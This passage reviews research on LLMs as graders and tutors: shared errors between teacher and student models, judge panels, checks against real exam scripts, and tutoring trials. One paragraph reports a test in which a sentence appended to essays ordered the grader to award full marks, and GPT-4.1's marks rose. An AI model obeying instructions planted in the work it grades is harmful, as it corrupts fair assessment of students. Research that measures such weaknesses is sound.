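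Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that any method could gain. If ρ is the correlation between the human marks and the teacher's verdicts, each human mark can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

marks. In the correlated example, ρ² is 0.43 and the limit is 1.76, so 200 marks are worth at most about 350. With independent errors, the limit is 1.86, although fewer of the gradings are correct. Shared errors therefore make a teacher less useful for saving marks even when they raise its grading accuracy.

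Their main result covers teachers that are no better than the student. If the teacher's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the student's answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The teacher's verdicts can then at most double the effective number of human marks, however many answers the teacher grades. Suppose the student gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the teacher grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The teacher makes 100 grading mistakes while looking for 100 wrong answers, so its verdicts are a poor substitute for human marks.

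The proof assumes right-or-wrong marks, a random sample of human-marked answers, and an unbiased method that ignores the content of the questions. It also assumes that grading and answering are about equally hard. If checking is much easier than solving, or developers have trained a specialised grader, the teacher can be more accurate than the student and the savings can be larger. A teacher that makes half as many mistakes as the student raises the limit on savings from twofold to fourfold. A mark scheme may help in the same way.

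The limit is most restrictive for strong student models. GPT-5.1 scored 98% or more on the undergraduate physics problems, so a teacher would need to get more than 98% of its verdicts right to avoid the limit.

Actual savings were usually smaller. When Dorner and colleagues used leading models' answers as the answer key for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the gain stayed below a factor of two for every student except the much weaker Llama 2 7B, even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below two when the student was about as strong as the judge or stronger.

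### Shared errors among graders that follow written criteria

In most of the studies so far, the judge relies on its own answer. Teacher models often work from written criteria instead, which might make their errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two very different kinds of grader. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are language models that reason before giving a verdict. Jev and Perplexity's Decider are "decision models", which only return a probability for each permitted verdict.

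All five models graded the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven collections with human marks. The texts included students' chemistry answers, English learners' essays and chatbot replies. For each of the seven sets graded on a scale, the researchers took a decision model's 12 most confident wrong verdicts and checked how often the three language models gave the same wrong verdict.

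| Decision model | Errors repeated | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rate is how often each language model gave that same wrong verdict on other texts with the same criterion and human mark, so it accounts for a general tendency to mark too high or too low.

These figures describe only the most confident errors. The language models repeated Jev's errors as a whole more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the essays. Many of the "errors" are also debatable, because a model that sides with a minority of human raters is not necessarily wrong. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed.

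Graders can make the same mistakes without misunderstanding the subject, as the essay ratings show. Human raters placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, but Jev and the three language models each placed at most 4.2% there. Comparing only Jev and the three models with one another would have made their harsh marks look reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Not every model shared the problem, since the Decider's marks were much closer to those of the human raters.

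The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which a cheap grader keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. This saved money but hardly improved accuracy. With the three language models as the second grader, the best cascade beat the best single grader by only 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the human marks to choose the confidence threshold. A second grader can only help on the answers it receives, and Jev did not pass on the errors it was confident about. The language models would have repeated most of those errors anyway.

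### Why a panel of graders has fewer votes than members

Another remedy is to have several teacher models vote. Suppose three teachers each accept 90 of the student's 300 wrong answers, as in the correlated example. A majority vote accepts only about 65 if their false acceptances are independent, but it still accepts all 90 if the teachers accept the same wrong answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close a real panel comes to independence. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label served as the standard. The effective number of votes is

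n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding judges with similarly correlated errors can never raise it above 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. Adjusting for how hard each item was, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of this gap.

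The panel barely beat its best member, which was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each one's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges voted independently.

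Comparing a panel with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because researchers need human marks to find out which judge is best. Kohli notes that earlier work by Verga and colleagues, which found panels helpful, compared them with the average judge. A panel protects against choosing a bad judge. On the first dataset, individual judges' accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%, and the panel matched the best judge without anyone having to know which one it was.

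Agreement among all the judges is also weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. The nine judges gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. These items include many on which people disagree, so the rate may be lower in subjects with clear answers.

A stricter voting rule can catch more errors, but it also rejects more right answers. If the three independent teachers had to accept an answer unanimously, they would accept only about 8 of the 300 wrong answers. But each teacher also rejects 50 of the 700 right answers, and if those rejections are independent too, the panel would reject about 140 right answers. Requiring unanimity doesn't catch errors that all the graders share, and it probably works best for proofs, where someone can check whether the step that a grader flagged is really wrong.

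### Looking for shared errors without human marks

Human marks are expensive, so a way to find shared errors without them would be valuable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how far this is possible. They had 15 open models, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, judge whether fixed claims were true. A "false agreement" occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

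p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If one grader accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, their errors would overlap on 0.5% of false claims if the errors were independent, and on 5%, the maximum, if the first grader repeated all of the second's errors.

After the models' own verdicts were adjusted for their tendency to say yes, false agreement averaged 13.3%. The graders' individual error rates accounted for 9.3 points of this, and the correlation between their errors accounted for 4.0. Making the graders more accurate would therefore have helped more than making them more different from one another.

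The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They used these to compare model pairs within and across families. With one type of probe, pairing across families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a teacher from another family seems to reduce false agreement by about one percentage point at most. The models in these tests judged fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when models judge one another's answers.

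One check for shared errors uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both contradicts itself, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the "consistency floor", because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

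Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those, they also both accept the true claim, so the check finds six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Those answers are consistent, so without an answer key nobody can distinguish them from correct ones.

This blind spot is serious for grading because a teacher model that shares a student's mistake will usually accept the wrong answer and reject the right one, so asking it both questions won't expose the mistake. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. The check also finds fewer errors as models become more consistent, even if they still share errors. It also requires pairs of claims that can't both be true, because a correct model would accept two true claims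 and appear to contradict itself.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on both models' activations to pick out the false claims among those that both models had accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on only one model's activations did just as well, and a probe trained to recognise true claims did better, at 90%. All of these methods needed labelled examples from the same dataset, and the detector's success rate fell to about 65% on datasets it had not seen.

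## Checks against real student work and real learning

Marks on model-written answers show how a teacher model grades a student model. To check whether it grades real students the same way, we need answers they wrote, and to check whether its tutoring helps them learn, we need their test results.

In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark 520 handwritten submissions from 416 people. Of those people, 350 sat a national theory paper in the Indian Physics Olympiad, 26 attended the selection camp for the national team, and 40 took a university exam in quantum mechanics. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used 1,545 essays from trial runs of Estonia's national exams. Yeadon and colleagues used only model-written answers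 for their structured physics questions, but their graders also marked essays and plots, some by students and some by language models.

| Work | Human mark | Correlation with human marks | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics exams, 520 submissions | Official score, after a second examiner's check | 0.91 to 0.97 | Too high in every comparison |
| Estonian essays, year 9 (781) | Mean of two markers | Not reported | −3.7 to +1.7 out of 27 |
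| Estonian essays, year 12 (764) | Mean of two markers | Not reported | +1.7 to +4.7 out of 27 |
| Physics essays, 55 sets of five | Mean of five markers | −0.01 to 0.15 | −14 out of 100 |
| Physics plots, 100 submissions | Three markers | 0.84 to 0.91 | −5 out of 100 |

The first row covers the first of two marking rounds, and the physics essay row covers blind grading.

### Where real scripts give the same picture

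Physics allows the closest comparison between real student work and model-written answers. After the first round, Pathak and colleagues studied where GPT-5.5 and the examiners disagreed and rewrote some of the instructions. They then had the model mark everything again, page by page, citing the evidence for each mark. For individual question parts, the second round's correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across question types, with average errors of 7% to 11% of the marks. When Donaldson and colleagues had newer graders mark GPT-4o's answers one at a time, the correlations were 0.81 to 0.92 and the average errors were 8 to 13 points.

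So the model-written answers gave a fair idea of the error to expect. But GPT-5.5 is newer than any grader in that comparison, the olympiad questions were harder, the mark schemes were unusually detailed and the scripts were handwritten. A stronger grader on a harder test can have the same error as a weaker grader on an easier one, so the match may be luck. The second round may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers revised the instructions after seeing its mistakes on these same scripts. They say the improvement needs to be confirmed on a new exam.

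Some of the failures also resemble earlier ones. On a question that asked for a sketch of a thermodynamic cycle, GPT-5.5 gave the mark for shape to sketches whose curves bent the wrong way. It had been given the correct drawing, but it stopped making this mistake only when the marking scheme described the curvature in words. GPT-4 had similarly approved a solution whose visible steps looked right but which left out an entire field component.

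### Where it changes

Models don't always over-mark student work. In Estonia, Gemini 2.0 Flash marked year 9 essays 1.1 points too low on average and year 12 essays 1.7 points too high. Adding 1.1 points to every mark to correct the year 9 results would have made the year 12 marks 2.8 points too high on average.

Karjus and colleagues report figures showing that between 36% and 68% of the models' total scores fall within the range of the human scores, depending on the model and year group. This contradicts their conclusion that the models always stay within that range. The range is also generous, because it runs from the sum of the lower human marks in nine categories to the sum of the higher ones.

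The correlations for the physics essays are much lower, near zero, but this test hardly distinguishes a good grader from a bad one because the human marks are mostly noise. The average rank correlation between two markers' scores was only 0.05. With so little agreement, even a grader that knew each script's true quality would correlate at only about 0.4 with the average of all five markers.

A small average error can be misleading. When Yeadon and colleagues added five sets of marked examples to the prompt, the average error of the five models' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2. That is less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed, yet the correlation with human marks stayed near zero. The models had learned what marks people usually give, but had not got any better at telling which essays deserved them.

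Real students may also try things that a simulated student won't unless a researcher thinks of them, such as ordering the grader to award full marks. When Karjus and colleagues added a sentence doing this to the end of 100 essays, GPT-4.1's marks rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27.

Results from programming courses are mixed. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 students in which AI and human marks had no significant correlation, and an evaluation across several courses in which they correlated strongly.

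### What would have happened to the candidates

Pathak and colleagues compared the decisions that would have followed from the two sets of marks.

| Decision | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad team of five, from 26 candidates | 5 of 5 the same | 5 of 5 the same |
| Top 10 of 350 on the national paper | 3 of 10 the same | 7 of 10 the same |
| Top 40 of 350 on the national paper | 31 of 40 the same | 31 of 40 the same |
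| University course grades | 26 of 40 the same | 34 of 40 the same |

Choosing the same team is impressive, but it is one cutoff in one year, and each candidate had sat five papers. The top 40 is probably more informative, because the national paper is used to choose the 35 to 40 people who go to the camp. If GPT-5.5 had chosen 40, nine places would have gone to different candidates. A second panel of examiners might also have changed some of those places, but nobody re-marked the papers to check.

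Errors on separate questions partly cancel in the total, so the correlation can be above 0.9. Candidates can still lose places because small differences decide who is above the cutoff. In the second round, the model gave exactly the official mark on 70% of question parts, but on only 33% of those where the examiner had given partial credit.

Having the model report its confidence helps people decide which marks to check first. On the camp papers, it reported confidence in its marks for 1,724 of the 1,898 parts and flagged none of them for review, but 87 of those marks were more than a point away from the official ones.

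The Estonian study did not simulate pass or fail decisions. Karjus and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one of the two markers, with a person settling large differences. In the 2024 finals, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker. With a model that scores essays 4.7 points too high, many more would probably need one, which would use up some of the time the model saved.

### How far tutoring studies get towards learning

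For tutoring, Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports.

| Level | Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component works, or a single response is good | 12 |
| E2 | The teaching looks good to a judge or on a rubric | 49 |
| E3 | Later behaviour or task results improve | 17 |
| E4 | Real learners gain | 9 |
| E5 | Real learners remember it later or apply it to new material | 1 |

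The ladder ranks claims, not the quality of the research, and many of the 88 studies did not aim to measure learning. A rise in a student model's score counts as E3 at most, so the review places the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained on such a score at E3.

According to the review's study-by-study coding, none of the ten studies that measured human learning also used simulated students. The reviewed studies therefore can't show whether a tutor that improves a simulated student also improves a real one.

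Two of the human trials show why the upper levels matter. Ruffle&Riley, a system in which two AI characters talk a student through a lesson, raised engagement but did not significantly improve short-term learning compared with reading. In a study of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, long-term access alone did not lead students to have substantial tutoring conversations. No simulation would have predicted this result, because simulated students always show up and reply.

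LLM tutors can improve test scores, however. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admission exam. Each participant then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 points more than the videos did and came within 0.6 points of human tutoring.

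The same study also ranked the AI tutors on their lesson plans, practice problems and conversations, and Anthropic's models did well on all three. But among the strongest quarter of students in the mathematics section, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini tutors. Northcutt and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and it covers only some of the students, so it suggests but does not prove that the tutors judged to teach best are not always the ones whose students learn most.

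### Five ways a simulated student flatters a tutor

Adak and colleagues list five hazards:

- Fake confusion. The simulator expresses a misunderstanding without any gap in knowledge behind it, or gets over it unrealistically fast.
- Competence leakage. The simulator uses knowledge that the student it plays shouldn't have, so a weak tutor appears to succeed. The solution comes from the simulator here, not from the tutor.
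- Profile leakage. The description of the student dictates the replies. For example, a simulator described as a visual learner might improve whenever it sees a diagram, which makes personalised teaching look more effective than it is.
- Circularity between simulator and judge. The same model, or a close relative, plays the student and also sets the reward or judges the conversation. A tutor can then score well by suiting that model family's preferences.
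- Mismatched learning dynamics. The simulator seeks help, persists or responds to teaching in ways that students don't.

An evaluation can be circular even without a language model as judge. Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, describe a tutor that uses formulae to estimate a learner's mental load and motivation. They checked these estimates on synthetic learners whose mental states came from the same family of formulae. This check could show that the software was consistent, but couldn't establish that the formulae describe real people.

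The review recommends evaluating with several model families and adding independent checks with people. The human checks are essential because models from different families can still share errors.

### Whether anyone has compared the rankings

No published study appears to have ranked the same tutors, or the same graders, with both simulated and real students. A few come close.

Rumble and colleagues tested the three modes of their tutor on 14,143 simulated interactions and then with eight real students on a master's course. In simulation, the tutoring mode beat its targets, but the quiz mode scored 0.75 for how well its questions matched the course, below its target of 0.80. By contrast, all eight students said that the quiz questions fitted the course, but only three agreed that the tutoring mode adapted properly when they were unsure. One student got through a tutoring dialogue by pasting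 the tutor's own text back to it.

This compares modes within one tutor, and it measures students' opinions rather than their learning. Five of the eight students had used the system only once or twice. A model judge scored the simulation, but the students filled in a questionnaire, so the reversal may come from the different measures rather than the different learners.

The physics essays come closest to checking the grading against real student work, because the same teacher models marked essays by students and by models, and people marked all of them. Human markers gave the two groups almost identical averages, 66.2 for students and 66.4 for models. The teacher models gave lower marks to the model-written essays, and in blind grading the error of their combined mark was 5.4 marks larger on those essays than on the students'. A study with only model-written essays would have made these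 graders look harsher than they are with students. The comparison covers average errors, but it doesn't show whether the five graders would rank in the same order on both groups of essays.

GPT-4.1 did the opposite in Estonia, giving its own 20 essays an average of 26.95 out of 27, compared with 18.2 for the students' essays. No person marked those 20 essays, and the prompt used to write them included guidance based on the marking criteria, so they may have deserved high marks.

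Simulated students may also favor the wrong tutors when they rate feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared models' ratings with those of real learners and found that models overrate feedback that is very detailed or full of symbols. A ranking based on such ratings would reward tutors for writing that way.

Research on search engines has gone further with this question. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between how human-like simulated users seemed to a classifier and whether they ranked search systems correctly. Narrower measures, such as how closely the simulator matched how far down the results people click, had stronger correlations with correct ranking, about 0.4 in magnitude. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model's relevance judgements ranked search systems much as official assessors did, with a rank correlation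 of up to 0.91, but when the same model played a user, it wrote messages three times as long as real ones. How realistic a simulated student sounds might therefore be a poor guide to whether it ranks tutors correctly.

Earlier simulated learners had some success in education. *TutorGym* (2025) cites programs from before the LLM era that predicted experimental results and reproduced students' learning curves without being fitted to student data. Unlike prompted language models, those programs had to learn the material from instruction.

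*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a study of AI agents outside education, recommends reporting whether a ranking stays the same when real people replace the simulated users. It also warns that agreement among several simulators can't replace this check.

### A matched test for one pipeline

Suppose researchers want to know whether model-written physics answers rank teacher models correctly. They could settle it for that pipeline as follows:

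1. Choose about 100 questions that students have already answered, and get permission to use several answers to each.
2. Have the student models answer the same questions, and type up the students' scripts so that both kinds of answer look alike.
3. Mix the answers together and have at least two people mark each one without knowing who wrote it.
4. Have every teacher model grade every answer, with the same mark scheme and with prompts that the researchers fixed before seeing any human marks.
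5. Compare each teacher model's error on the two kinds of answer.

For each teacher model, the quantity of interest is

shift = average error on real answers − average error on simulated answers.

Here is an invented result, in percentage points:

| Teacher model | Simulated answers | Real answers | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| B | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The simulation overestimates graders A and B but ranks them in the right order. It ranks C last, although C is the best grader of real work. Errors in the simulation can change which grader looks best only if they differ between graders.

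The researchers should run the comparison twice, once with all the answers and once with only real and simulated answers that have the same human marks. The first run would test the pipeline as people use it. The second would show whether the kind of mistake matters, apart from the number of mistakes. They should also split the real scripts into two halves and compare the rankings from each. If the halves rank A and B differently, nobody can expect the simulated answers to rank them correctly.

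The number of answers needed depends on how close the graders are. If the difference between two graders' errors varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 12 points, 400 answers of each kind would measure the difference between their shifts to within about 1.7 points. Grading errors tend to be similar for answers to the same question, so the real margin would be wider, and adding questions would help more than adding answers to the same ones.

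The tutoring version needs far more people. Northcutt and colleagues have already collected the human results and released their data and code, so another team could give the same tutors simulated students and compare the rankings. But individual gains in their study had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each AI tutor had roughly 150 sessions, so two tutors would have to differ by almost four points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Some of the tutors in *EducationQ* were within half a point of one another. Measuring the difference between two real tutors to within one point would take about 2,000 sessions with each.
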